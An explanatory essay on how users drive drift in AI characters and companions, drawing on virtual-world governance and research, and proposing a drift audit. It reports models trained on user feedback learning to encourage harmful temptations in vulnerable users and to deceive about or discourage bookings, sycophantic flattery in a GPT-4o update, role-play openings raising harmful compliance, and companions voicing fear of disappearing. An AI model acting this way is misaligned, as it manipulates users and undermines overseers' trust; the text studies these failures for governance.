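# How User Communities Change AI Characters, and What Virtual Worlds Learned about Governing Roleplay

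## Platform characters and the virtual worlds before them

An AI character is a conversational program with a name, a manner of speaking and usually a face. Companies create such characters to sell assistants, companions and games. Users, alone and in groups, push them towards behaviour the makers did not plan, much of it sexual. Virtual worlds, which are persistent online places that many people share through characters they control, offer a precedent. Their operators have written and enforced rules for people who roleplay together since the early 1990s. For both virtual worlds and AI characters, the operator is the company or group that runs the service and can change its rules.

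### How a company makes a character

An AI product's persona is the stable name, manner and values it presents to its users. The persona comes from several layers of work that different people control, and no single document contains it.

Platform characters run on a language model. Its developer first trains it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. That writing includes the speech of many real and fictional people, so a model that predicts it well can continue in many of their voices. Developers then use further training, called post-training, to make the helpful assistant the default voice. They use curated conversations for this, along with feedback training, which adjusts the model towards replies that users rate highly or that keep them engaged. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that someone talking to an AI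 assistant is in effect talking to a character in a story the model is generating. Anthropic, the AI company that published the argument, adds that human-like behaviour seems to arise by default, and that its developers would not know how to train an assistant without it.

Some measurements support this one company's theory. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) took three openly available models and a list of 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and teenager. They gave each model five different instructions to play each role and asked 240 questions under each instruction, for 1,200 answers per role. While the model answered, they recorded the numbers inside its network. They averaged those numbers over the answers that did express the role, which gave each role a position in a kind of map. The roles differed most along a direction running from fantastical figures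 (bard, ghost, leviathan) to sober professional ones (evaluator, reviewer, consultant), and the default assistant lay almost at the professional extreme. For one of the models, Google's Gemma 2, the researchers could also examine the version from before it was trained as an assistant, and they found a nearly identical map.

So the characters already exist when the company starts shaping its assistant, and post-training seems to place the assistant among them without removing the others. In ordinary chat, though, the map accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in the models' internal activity, and all three models are small compared with those the large companies now sell.

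The next layer is the system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation to set the character. These are written in ordinary language, and a model may follow them only partly. Lu and colleagues sorted models' answers into three grades. In the first, the model played the role fully and never mentioned being an AI. In the second, it still called itself an AI but borrowed some of the role's traits. In the third, it did not take on the role. Roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer, typically produced the second grade, with the model offering legal advice while describing itself as a language model. For anyone governing a character, the written description is therefore evidence of what the company wanted, but only weak evidence of what users will meet.

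Companies seldom publish full system prompts, but the forms they give amateurs show what goes into a character description. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024) guides people building their own characters on Meta's service. The maker writes a description (who the character is), instructions (how it behaves, how long its replies run, whether it uses slang) and example responses for it to imitate. Makers also put forbidden topics in the instructions, and Meta suggests writing "refuse" in capitals. It also tells makers to drop "please" and "thank you", since firm commands work better. A chat window beside the form lets the maker test each change.

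Memory is on by default in AI Studio, so a character can remember personal details a user mentions and bring them up in later conversations. The user can inspect or delete what it has stored. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, also acts on details a person mentioned only once and makes suggestions unprompted, though the person can tell it to forget. After a few weeks, two users of the same character are no longer talking to quite the same one, even if its system prompt hasn't changed.

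Voice and picture come last, and they are what most people recognise. Some time after the launch, Meta gave Muse a mascot, Jolly, which *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* (Sataua, 2026) describes as fuzzy and customisable, with rosy cheeks. OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, agents whose optional cartoon figures wear berets and bow ties. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, told Sataua that people may infer from a cute, friendly character that the agent behind it is safe and trustworthy, before they have had much chance to judge its work. However, the picture and the agent's conduct come from separate processes.

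### Platform characters and user-made characters

A platform character, such as Muse with its Jolly face, is a persona that the company supplies and promotes. A user-made character is a persona that a user writes and may publish for others on the same service. The largest collection of these is probably on Character.AI, a chatbot service founded in 2021. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 18 million chatbots there by 2025, many modelled on celebrities or on figures from films and games.

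Platform characters and user-made ones differ mainly in who is responsible for the description. The company writes a platform character's description, chooses its face, and can change both for everyone overnight. With a user-made character, the company controls the underlying model and the conditions of publication. In AI Studio, a character set to "Only Me" doesn't need to be published, while one meant for close friends or for everyone goes into a review queue first. When a maker edits a published character, it goes back for approval, and the last published version stays live in the meantime. Meta also attributes each character to its maker's Instagram profile.

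Muse blurs this line. Its users can name the agent, create its picture and customise how it communicates, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported on launch day. The customised agent is still Meta's product and runs on Meta's model, but a fair part of what the user sees is the user's own work. When such a character misbehaves, it may take some effort to establish whether it was Meta's character or the user's.

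### Virtual worlds and who held power in them

Shared virtual places are older than the Web, as the design magazine Metropolis points out. The early ones were entirely text. The programmer Pavel Curtis ran one of them, LambdaMOO, from a computer at a Xerox research centre in California. Its users typed commands to walk, speak or pick something up, and read descriptions of rooms and of whoever else was in them. An avatar is the character through which a person acts in a virtual world, and in LambdaMOO it was a name and a paragraph of prose. Meta also uses the word for an AI character's profile picture, but no person acts through that picture. Later worlds added graphics. Habbo, from the Finnish company Sulake, is a cartoon hotel whose mostly teenage users furnish their own rooms. Second Life, which the American company Linden Lab opened in 2003, is three-dimensional.

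Second Life is still running, and Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, describes it in a public guide, *Second Life*. Its users, whom Linden Lab calls residents, build most of the places and objects, from beaches and cities to clothes and furniture. They trade these and land using a currency they can buy with real money. They talk by voice, in private messages, or in public text that anyone nearby can read.

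Operators, owners of land or rooms, and ordinary users each held some power in these worlds. The operator owned the servers and could rewrite the code, close an account or delete a building. In LambdaMOO, the administrators with these powers were called wizards. Owners of land or rooms decided who could come in and what went on there, within limits the operator set. A landowner in Second Life can bar an avatar from a plot, and some regions have no voice chat. Ordinary users had less formal power, but they had made nearly everything worth visiting, and they could complain, organise or leave.

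Linden Lab also sets rules by place, giving each region one of three maturity ratings: General, Moderate or Adult. Residents aged 16 or 17 can enter only General regions. Adults can enter General and Moderate regions by default but must turn on access to Adult regions in their settings.

An AI product has an operator and users, but little between them. The closest equivalent to a landowner in a virtual world is the creator of a published character, who writes its description and decides whether friends or strangers may talk to it.

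### Roleplay, and the age of a character

In roleplay, people speak and act as characters in an imagined situation that they develop as they go. They still bring their ordinary identities along, as Ma and colleagues note from earlier research on games, so experienced players distinguish between speaking in character, as the figure in the story, and out of character, as themselves. A pirate's threat to a merchant is not a real threat, but a player who breaks off to say that the scene has gone too far means it. Players in text often put out-of-character remarks in double brackets to prevent confusion, and a moderator who reads a chat log without knowing this convention will badly misjudge some cases.

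People who roleplay with AI characters also speak in both ways. Ma and colleagues analysed 22,374 discussions from the Character.AI forum on Reddit, dating from October 2022 to March 2025, and concluded that users are performers and directors at once, playing a part opposite the chatbot while also steering how it plays its own. These discussions are what users chose to tell each other in highly ranked threads, so they are better evidence of how users understand what they are doing than of what happens in the chats themselves. The distinction is less clear for the AI, because when a model drops a role it speaks as the default assistant, which Marks and colleagues regard as another character.

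Ageplay is roleplay in which an adult plays a character of another age, usually a child. It may or may not be sexual. Two adults who act out a family dinner, with one playing an eight-year-old, are engaged in ageplay, and many operators would see no harm in it. A real fifteen-year-old who poses as an adult is not engaged in ageplay, but this gives the operator a different and possibly worse problem. Age assurance covers every method of establishing a user's age, from a declared birthday to a face scan, but it does not establish the age of the character the user plays.

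An age-ambiguous character is one whose stated age, looks and manner do not agree, or who has no stated age. AI characters easily become age-ambiguous because several parts of a character can each suggest an age. The description may give one age while the image generator draws another and the instructions call for the vocabulary of a third. One of Meta's sample descriptions asks for a man in his 70s in an old basketball jersey, so the text and the picture should match, but makers don't have to be so specific. Lu and colleagues found that "teenager" is among the roles models can play on request. Jolly, the mascot of Meta's Muse agent, is a mild case of age ambiguity. Muse is for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), yet Jolly looks like a soft toy, and on 30 September the children's advocacy group Fairplay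 objected to the use of kids' mascots for AI agents.

### Why sexual roleplay came early

Sexual roleplay was already taking place in virtual worlds when they were still text-only, and it reached AI characters about as quickly. Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026. By 25 September, The A.V. Club's *We're aware of Meta's push to sex-meme its AI mascot* (2026) had described sexualised images of Jolly on social media. Meta's chief AI officer had posted some of them, so users were not the only ones sexualising the character. On 12 November, Cole's *No One Is Like This* (2026) reported that Muse would engage in sexual roleplay while posing as a real person.

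The most likely explanation is that both settings supply tools and leave the story to the user. Second Life gives residents building tools, and Character.AI gives users an empty form to fill in. People can put whatever they want into the story, and for some that includes sex. Privacy also helps, since Second Life lets people exchange one-to-one messages without knowing each other's names, and a chatbot involves no other person who could refuse or gossip. Sexual roleplay can also be done entirely in text, which mattered in 1993 and matters again with language models, because their training enables them to produce most kinds of writing. Makers of companion products also often design them to become friends or romantic partners, and someone has to write and maintain any limit on how far a romance goes.

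It is harder to establish how large a part sex plays. The eSafety Commissioner calls sexual content a significant part of some Second Life communities but adds that people use the world for many other things. Ma and colleagues found that users' motives on the Character.AI forum included company and immersion in a favourite fictional world. An operator planning for sexual roleplay can be almost certain it will happen, but most users may have come for something else.

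The main events, by date:

- 1993: LambdaMOO, the "Mr. Bungle" case, a sexual assault in text by one user's character on others
- 2007: Second Life, the ageplay scandal and Linden Lab's ban
- 2012: Habbo, a British television investigation and the silencing of all chat
- 2023: Replika, a companion chatbot, and the withdrawal of its erotic roleplay
- 2026: Meta's Muse, from its launch in September to the reports of sexual roleplay that autumn

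## How users change a character

An avatar in a virtual world changes when the person controlling it decides to play it differently. An AI character has no such person, but users still cause much of the change in its behaviour. Persona drift is a lasting or repeated departure of a character's behaviour from its written description. Users can cause it in five ways, which differ mostly in how many people encounter the changed character.

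| Route | What changes | Who meets the change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single conversation | The text the model is responding to | One user | Experiments, mostly with simulated users |
| Shared instructions | Text that users save, copy and reuse | Each user who adopts it | Experiments show that instructions alter behaviour; only users' reports show them spreading |
| Published characters | The catalogue of characters on offer | Anyone who picks one | Large counts of what users have published |
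| Ratings and time spent | The model, or the choice among its replies | Potentially everyone on the service | Experiments with real and simulated users, and one company's account of a failure |
| Public posts | Search results and future training text | Potentially users of any company's model | Inference |

Researchers also use the term "persona drift" for a change in a character that arises during one conversation and would be gone in the next. Most of the experiments study this short-lived kind. It still matters to an operator, because thousands of users may push a character the same way, and a character with memory can carry some of the change into later conversations.

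### A single conversation

A language model generates each reply from the system prompt, anything the service has stored about the user, and the conversation so far. At the start, the company has written most of this text, but after an hour the user and the character may have written nearly all of it, so the same model is now continuing a different text.

Lu and colleagues used their map of roles, which placed the default assistant at one extreme, to watch this happen. Their Assistant Axis is the line between the average position of all the roles and the position of the default assistant. A model's place on it indicates how assistant-like the model is at a given moment. They then had another AI play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, talk resembling therapy, and philosophical discussion about AI. For each kind, they invented five users with 20 topics each,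 for a total of 100 conversations of up to 15 turns.

All three models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code and prose. They moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever of the three AIs played the user. None of these simulated users was trying to break the model's rules.

A model's position on the axis depends heavily on what the user has just asked for, which suggests quick shifts more than slow erosion. The researchers found that the user's latest message alone accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Messages that drew models away included painful confidences, requests to write in a particular voice, and pressure to describe the model's own nature or experiences. Requests for checklists,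 edits and technical explanations kept models where they were. Roleplay and confidences make up much of people's ordinary conversation with a companion, and these are the kinds of message that move a model most.

The movement can also reverse. In one test, a user told a model to play a broker of illegal financial information, and it complied. After several ordinary how-to questions, the model had returned to the assistant's range. It refused a further improper request in about half of the repeated runs.

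Lu and colleagues had models play a role in 2,750 opening exchanges, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the opening moved a model from the assistant, the more often it complied, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Distance isn't harmful in itself, since "angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from the assistant and the demon complied more. When the researchers stopped two of the models from moving beyond their usual range on the axis, harmful replies to role-based attacks fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on tests of ability. This result is the best reason to think that position on the axis contributes to harmful replies and isn't merely correlated with them.

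These conversations began without a system prompt, so the results apply to the default assistant rather than a named character. That assistant may become something like a companion over a long talk about grief. Characters assigned by a prompt seem to drift the other way, toward the default assistant. A flirtatious companion, for example, may turn bland over a long talk about spreadsheets. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models started to stray from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation and eventually reverted to their default habits. One suggested cause is that the model gives the system prompt less weight as other text accumulates. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes that the eight-round result came from an old model, Llama 2, in conversation with itself, so the figure is a poor guide to current products,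 though the direction of the drift is still useful to know.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) later tested this with more commercial models, using an AI to play four invented adults, including a 22-year-old student and a recently widowed 58-year-old retiree. Each opened with an ordinary request. In some conversations, the simulated user then increasingly treated the chatbot as human, grew attached to it, or came to depend on it for decisions. Other conversations combined all three pressures, and a control group had none. The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models from four companies, and an AI judge scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the user).

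Six of the eight models scored significantly higher under combined pressure than in the control conversations. The other two were Anthropic's Claude models. Average scores across all conversations ranged from 0.14 for the smaller Claude to 0.99 for an older Grok model. Large and small models from the same company resembled each other more than they resembled models of similar size from other companies, probably because of how each company trains its models. An operator who chooses a model for a companion is therefore choosing part of the companion's character, whatever the system prompt says.

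The exact sizes are less reliable. A second AI judge, from OpenAI, ranked the models almost identically but found a significant rise in only four of the eight. It also found a 2.4-fold gap between the highest and lowest, compared with the first judge's sevenfold gap. Most of the non-Claude models gave more encouraging replies as the conversation went on, but the simulated user also pressed harder at each turn, so the scores would rise in much the same way whether a model was wearing down or just matching the strength of each request.

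Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two in *ContextEcho*. They used real programming sessions donated by volunteers, some of them very long. At 12 points in one session of 1,242 user turns, they copied the conversation, asked the copy a question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. In 17 of 23 models, the real session shifted the answers by at least 0.3 points on a four-step scale of how assistant-like they sounded. For example, a model that would normally say it has no preference might just answer "Python".

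When Ding and colleagues extended the test to 57 sessions, the shift had already appeared at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way in, and then declined slightly. Passages from unrelated sessions produced a similar effect. Real working text seems to change a model's manner early on, and further length adds little. Here too, the average shift depended on the judge. It was above zero with some of the five AI judges and below zero with others. Newer models vary just as widely. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points, GPT-6 hardly at all, and Claude Fable 5.1 by an amount in between.

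These results suggest that, for someone governing a character, the content of a chat is a better warning sign than its length. However, AI systems played most of the users, and none of the experiments included a months-long relationship.

### Instructions that users pass around

Users often try to keep what a conversation has produced when they like it. Many general-purpose chatbots let people save custom instructions, which the service adds to every new conversation, and users can also paste in their own notes. These texts function partly like a system prompt, but users write them and can share them with others.

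In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied people in close relationships with chatbots, mainly ChatGPT. They analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. They also ran a survey, keeping 43 of 502 responses after removing spam and careless answers. None of the 13 people they interviewed had set out to find a romantic partner. Several had started by using the chatbot for job applications or a piece of fiction, and the character had developed from there.

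People created their companions in two broad ways. Some wrote down the traits they wanted at the start. Others preferred to discover a personality through conversation and saved instructions only once it had settled. In at least one case, the companion wrote the instructions. This second approach preserves drift, because whatever the model happened to produce in the early weeks becomes the instructions it follows from then on.

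Interviewees put a good deal of work into upkeep. They kept documents recording milestones, past discussions and the companion's traits, some of them outside the chatbot service, and pruned them regularly because memory was limited. Sometimes the companion did most of the organising. Interviewees also reported companion messages that proposed such documents unprompted or expressed a fear of disappearing. When users give these documents back to the model, its earlier output becomes part of its later input.

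When an update changed a companion's behaviour, people tried to restore the old personality, often by repeating phrases or shared references they associated with it. Others moved their instructions and memory documents to another company's model, or to one running on their own computer. One interviewee who had moved to Grok found that the companion said the same things as before, if "maybe a little less poetic". Others doubted that the companion was still the same character after the move.

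A companion stored partly in a text file can outlast its operator's decision to change or withdraw it, and the next operator may receive the character without knowing anything about its history. Virtual worlds offer no close parallel. Linden Lab could delete a building in Second Life because the building existed only on the company's servers.

The forum influences how users change their companions, but its role is easy to overrate. A third of the discussion that Lee and colleagues sorted by topic consisted of reactions to model changes and strategies for coping with them. Survey respondents said they steered their companions more after joining communities where people shared such strategies. Yet when respondents ranked the influences on their relationship, they put themselves first, then the companion, the company, and the online community. Members also disagreed about how much steering was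 proper. Some gave direct orders, others hesitated to control the companion at all, and one interviewee rejected attempts to get round the rules as a kind of hacking.

Lu and colleagues' experiments with role prompts leave little doubt that written instructions can change how a model behaves. It is less certain how far any particular instruction spreads, or whether it has the same effect in another user's account. Lee and colleagues' evidence is what people said about their companions, and those who post on a forum about them or volunteer for an interview are probably the most committed users.

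### Characters published for strangers

Some users go further and publish a character for other people to talk to. This changes the selection of characters a newcomer finds, though the company's own characters stay the same. Of the five routes, this would be the most familiar to a virtual-world operator, since residents built most of Second Life too.

Character.AI users have an enormous selection of characters. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected characters from July 2024 to January 2025. They started with the creators featured on the home page, then added the people those creators followed, and took up to five characters from each. They analysed 2,135,118 greetings in English. A greeting is the message that opens every conversation with a character, so it sets the scene for the user and is the first text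 the model continues.

Most creators supplied little beyond a greeting. Only a third of the characters had a long description, and 4 per cent had a definition, the field that allows the most detail. For the rest, the model worked mainly from a few lines of greeting and filled in the character from what it had learned about similar figures. If a greeting casts somebody as a jealous husband, for example, the model will add many assumptions that the creator never wrote.

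Roughly one character in four came from an identifiable fandom, meaning a book, game, series or celebrity with an organised following. Lee and Joseph chose a method that would undercount such characters. Across fandoms, they found recurring situations such as toxic relationships and arranged marriages, and roleplay that explored gender expression. The characters' greetings often presented the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other figures in the scene. The search started with featured creators and followed those creators' connections, so it may under-represent less connected parts of the site.

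In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern using a different method. They gathered 5.76 million Character.AI characters from about 338,000 creators and closely examined 2,468 of them (the 1,468 most popular and a random sample of 1,000). The two main uses they identified were intimate roleplay, often with a young adult male character who held power over the user, and open-ended storytelling, often in a fantasy setting.

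Users' attention was extremely uneven. The median character in the popular group had received 28.8 million messages, about 36,000 times as many as the median of 796 in the random sample. An operator could therefore learn a great deal about how characters affect users by studying a few thousand popular ones. The many rarely used characters also matter, because a harmful one can go unnoticed among them. Kieserman and colleagues reported a character whose description called it a paedophile, and it was still on the site several months later.

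A published character can also appear to have drifted when it hasn't. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) chose a user-made companion based on a figure from a book she didn't know. He seemed a gentleman at first, but later he insulted her and objected to what she planned to wear to a party. She experienced this as a change, but the character may have been following a written description that she had never really known. The figure in the book has a mental illness, and the creator, who presumably knew the story, may have intended something close to this behavior.

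Lee and Joseph, like Kieserman and colleagues, counted what users had published and didn't follow users over time. It is therefore only an inference that a catalogue full of controlling boyfriends leads people to expect the same from a company's own characters. Kieserman and colleagues found some Reddit users complaining about too much sexual content and others about too little, so the catalogue doesn't seem to have produced one common expectation.

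### Ratings and time spent

Conversations, instructions and published characters change the model's input, while ratings can change the model itself. When a company trains a model on user feedback, some users' preferences may alter the replies everybody gets, including people who have never rated anything.

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues describe an early large test on Chai, an app where people chat with characters. They wanted replies that kept people talking. Users' star ratings were of little use because 84 per cent were the maximum four, so the researchers inferred approval from behaviour. They counted a reply as engaging if the user continued the conversation, or if the user didn't press the button for a different reply. They used these labels to train a second, smaller model to predict which replies would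 be engaging. The chatbot then drafted four replies each time, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted score.

The scoring model made conversations up to 70 per cent longer. In a separate thirty-day test on new users, the best version raised the share still using the app at the end by 30 per cent. The qualities that prolong a conversation seem to differ somewhat from those that bring users back. A scorer trained on whether the conversation continued lengthened conversations by 24 per cent and improved retention by 12 per cent. One trained on whether users accepted the first reply lengthened conversations by only 4 per cent but improved retention by 25 per cent.

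The Chai researchers used these signals to choose among the chatbot's drafts, without retraining it on them, and that can be enough to change a character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one draft in ten is flirtatious and the scorer always prefers flirtation. The chance that at least one of four drafts is flirtatious is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, so users would see flirtation in about a third of replies, even though the model still produces it in only a tenth of its drafts. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure flirtation or any other kind of content.

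Training on ratings goes a step further, because it changes the drafts as well. In a common version, the company seeks the highest average score but charges a penalty for moving away from the old model. The best new mix of replies then follows a simple rule:

new share ∝ old share × exp(r/β)

Here r is the average score for a type of reply, and β is the strength of the penalty, so a larger β means a smaller change. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so after multiplying, one rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent.

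In a hypothetical example, a character with β = 0.5 gives flirtatious replies 10 per cent of the time. All its other replies score 0. One user in ten wants flirtation and scores it +2, and everybody else scores it −1. The users who want flirtation supply 60 per cent of all ratings, so on average they rate about 13 times as often as other users.

If every rating counts once, the average is r = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8. The share of flirtatious replies then changes as follows:

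- Flirtatious replies: 0.10 × exp(0.8/0.5) = 0.10 × 4.95 = 0.495
- Other replies: 0.90 × exp(0) = 0.90
- New flirtatious share: 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.90) = about 35 per cent

If every user counts once instead, r = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.7. The multiplier becomes exp(−1.4), or about 0.25, and the share of flirtatious replies falls to about 3 per cent. The users and their tastes are the same in both cases, so the difference between 35 and 3 per cent comes entirely from how the scores are averaged. In this example, flirtation increases when flirtation-seekers supply more than a third of the ratings. A second round of training with the scores that produced the 35 per cent share would raise it to about 73 per cent.

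Counting each user once works as a remedy only if the model treats everyone alike. If the model can tell flirtation-seekers from other users, training can reward it for flirting with the first group and not the second. If the same rule is applied to each group separately, the model would flirt in about 86 per cent of replies to flirtation-seekers and about 1.5 per cent of replies to everyone else. The average across all users would still be about 10 per cent, the same as at the start, so an operator who watched only the average would miss the change.

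Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found this kind of targeting in an experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Over several rounds, they had small open models talk with simulated users, then trained the models on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the user told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the temptation, and the others rewarded it for sound advice.

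Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from what the conversation revealed about their character. It encouraged them and gave the rest appropriate advice. Descriptions of the susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the starting model had already had safety training and almost always behaved well.

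The obvious fixes only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training material. Having another AI screen out bad conversations before training helped more, but in a test about booking tickets, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking at all. Published tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem.

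Williams and colleagues simulated everyone in this experiment, chose settings where they expected trouble, and didn't study sexual roleplay. But a companion service has all the conditions their result needs: a minority with distinctive tastes, ratings from that minority, and cues that identify its members. People who want flirtation usually make it plain within a few messages. Giving it to them could be manipulation or just good service, and many operators would call it good service when the users are consenting adults. The training signal, however, contains no information about whether a user is lonely or fifteen years old.

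The best-documented failure in a commercial product was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

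The update had combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main signal keeping flattery in check, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither explanation was based on a controlled test. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and didn't publish results for the update with the rating signal removed.

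Other operators may learn more from how the update passed review than from the diagnosis. OpenAI's prepared tests gave good results, and in a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI was not testing specifically for sycophancy, and it relied on the favourable results and released the update. The trial measured what users approved of, so it was unlikely to show that the model had become too good at winning their approval.

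OpenAI added that a user's stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The routes can evidently compound, since ratings had shifted the model for everyone and each person's history could then shift it further.

### Public posts that come back

Users also write about characters in places the company doesn't control, such as forums, fan fiction and news comments. This writing can affect the character in two ways. A chatbot that searches the web may find posts about itself and use them in a reply the same day. More slowly, the posts may enter the text a company uses to train its next model. Since many companies collect text from the same public web, one product's reputation could affect another's.

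The case for the slower path builds on the finding that a model's characters are largely in place before assistant training. When Lu and colleagues pushed models at that early stage towards the assistant's end of the axis, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* discusses the further argument that developers specify the assistant only loosely, like a half-written fictional character, and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. If so, thousands of posts describing a named chatbot as someone's boyfriend, or jokes about Muse's mascot, could help fill those gaps.

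Each step is plausible, but none of this work has measured the whole chain from public posts to a changed platform character. Companies filter their training text, and later training may override whatever gets through. Some users have deliberately tried to influence a character this way. One person Lee and colleagues interviewed tried to get a personal anchor word, "sunflower", into Claude's training data, but there is no evidence that it worked.

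Microsoft's Tay is the usual example of the public changing a chatbot. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 and soon withdrew it after users drew offensive messages from it. Because those users were talking to Tay directly, the episode shows how fast hostile input can become embarrassing public output, but it reveals little about how posts can affect a new model months later through its training. Tay is more useful for understanding how people assign blame. Kieserman and colleagues point to research on how public discussion of such cases sometimes shifts responsibility from the company to the chatbot or its antagonistic users, as if the system were an unruly agent rather than a product that somebody managed.

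To test the slower path properly, a company would have to train two models that were identical except for the posts about one character in their training data, then compare how each played that character. This would be very expensive with a large commercial model but affordable with a small one. The search path is cheaper still to test, because an operator can ask a character the same questions with web search on and then off.

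## How to tell that a character has drifted, and who moved it

In a virtual world, an operator who finds something unexpected in a region can usually look up which account put it there. No similar record exists for a changed AI character. A flirtatious reply may come from the user's recent messages, a stored memory, a model update or a sentence in the system prompt, and it reads the same in every case. The operator has to find the cause by experiment, and has to start before anyone complains, because measuring a change requires knowing how the character behaved before it.

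### An audit, in order

The first step is to describe the intended character in statements that two people could check against a transcript and agree on. "Asks before it sends an email", which Meta promises of Muse, meets this standard, but "warm and playful" is too vague. The description should cover what the character must do, what it must never do, and what it may do if an adult asks. Sexual conversation often belongs in the last category, which writers may be tempted to leave out. Someone should also date and keep every version, because a company that quietly rewrites the description can make it seem that the character hasn't changed.

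The auditor then chooses a fixed set of test conversations. These should include everyday tasks, personal confidences, innocent roleplay, requests that the rules forbid, and harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. This last group helps the audit catch a character that has become prudish. Most tests can be short, since experiments so far suggest that the content of a chat changes a model's behavior more than its length does. A few should last hundreds of turns, because people talk to companions for that long.

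An AI can play the user and respond to whatever the character writes, but the auditor must then keep that AI unchanged too, or a change in the simulated user could be mistaken for a change in the character. The auditor can avoid this problem by giving each version of the character the same stored conversation up to the same point and scoring only the next reply, much as Ding and colleagues did with copied programming sessions. But this doesn't show where the new version would have taken the conversation on its own. With either method, the product team shouldn't see all the tests, because it might adjust the character, perhaps unintentionally, until the character passed them.

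The auditor runs the set before launch, then at regular intervals, say monthly, and after every change to the model, the system prompt or the memory feature. The auditor uses the same settings each time and records the versions in use. Running the whole set twice on a day when nothing has changed is also useful, because it shows how much the results vary by chance.

Scoring should be blind, because people who know that a reply came from a new version they suspect will probably find more wrong with it. The auditor therefore removes dates and version names and mixes old replies with new ones. If the scorer is an AI, the auditor has to use the same model in every round or have the new model rescore all the old replies. Singh et al. and Ding et al. each got different results from different AI judges, so a company that upgraded its judge between rounds could easily report drift when only the judge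 had changed.

### How many conversations a round needs

Suppose that before launch, 2 per cent of test conversations contained at least one unwanted reply, and the operator wants to notice if the share reaches 4 per cent. The operator must first choose two error rates. The significance level, here 5 per cent, is the chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. The power, here 80 per cent, is the chance of raising an alarm when the rate really has doubled. The number of conversations in each round is then roughly:

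n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The old and new rates are p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 corresponds to 5 per cent significance in a test for both rises and falls, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. Here the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 conversations per round. The auditor would expect about 23 bad conversations at the old rate and 46 at the new one.

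Much smaller audits would usually miss a change of this size. With 200 conversations per round, the expected counts are four and eight, and the auditor would notice the doubling only about one time in five. Detecting a rise from 2 to 3 per cent takes about 3,800 conversations per round, while detecting a rise from 2 to 10 per cent takes only about 140.

These figures assume perfect scoring. If the scorer catches 90 per cent of the bad conversations but also flags 3 per cent of the good ones, the two rounds will appear to have rates of 4.7 and 6.5 per cent. Because the gap is smaller and the false flags add noise, the auditor now needs about 2,700 conversations per round. Improving the scorer may well take less work than collecting more conversations.

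Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. Twelve monthly comparisons at 5 per cent significance, if independent, would produce at least one false alarm about 46 per cent of the time. A simple precaution is to repeat any round that suggests drift before acting on it.

The auditor should also, as far as possible, count different conversations rather than repeated runs. Running each of 114 openings ten times produces 1,140 conversations, which are good evidence of whether the model has changed on those openings but weaker evidence about users in general, who will open in thousands of other ways.

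### What the audit misses

The most serious gap is memory, because a test account normally starts empty, whereas a real user's character may have months of stored details. The auditor can run some test accounts for six months to build up a history, but few operators will maintain 1,140 of them for that long. With 140 such accounts, the audit would detect a jump to 10 per cent but would probably miss a doubling. Loading invented memories is quicker, but they would leave out details the auditor didn't think of.

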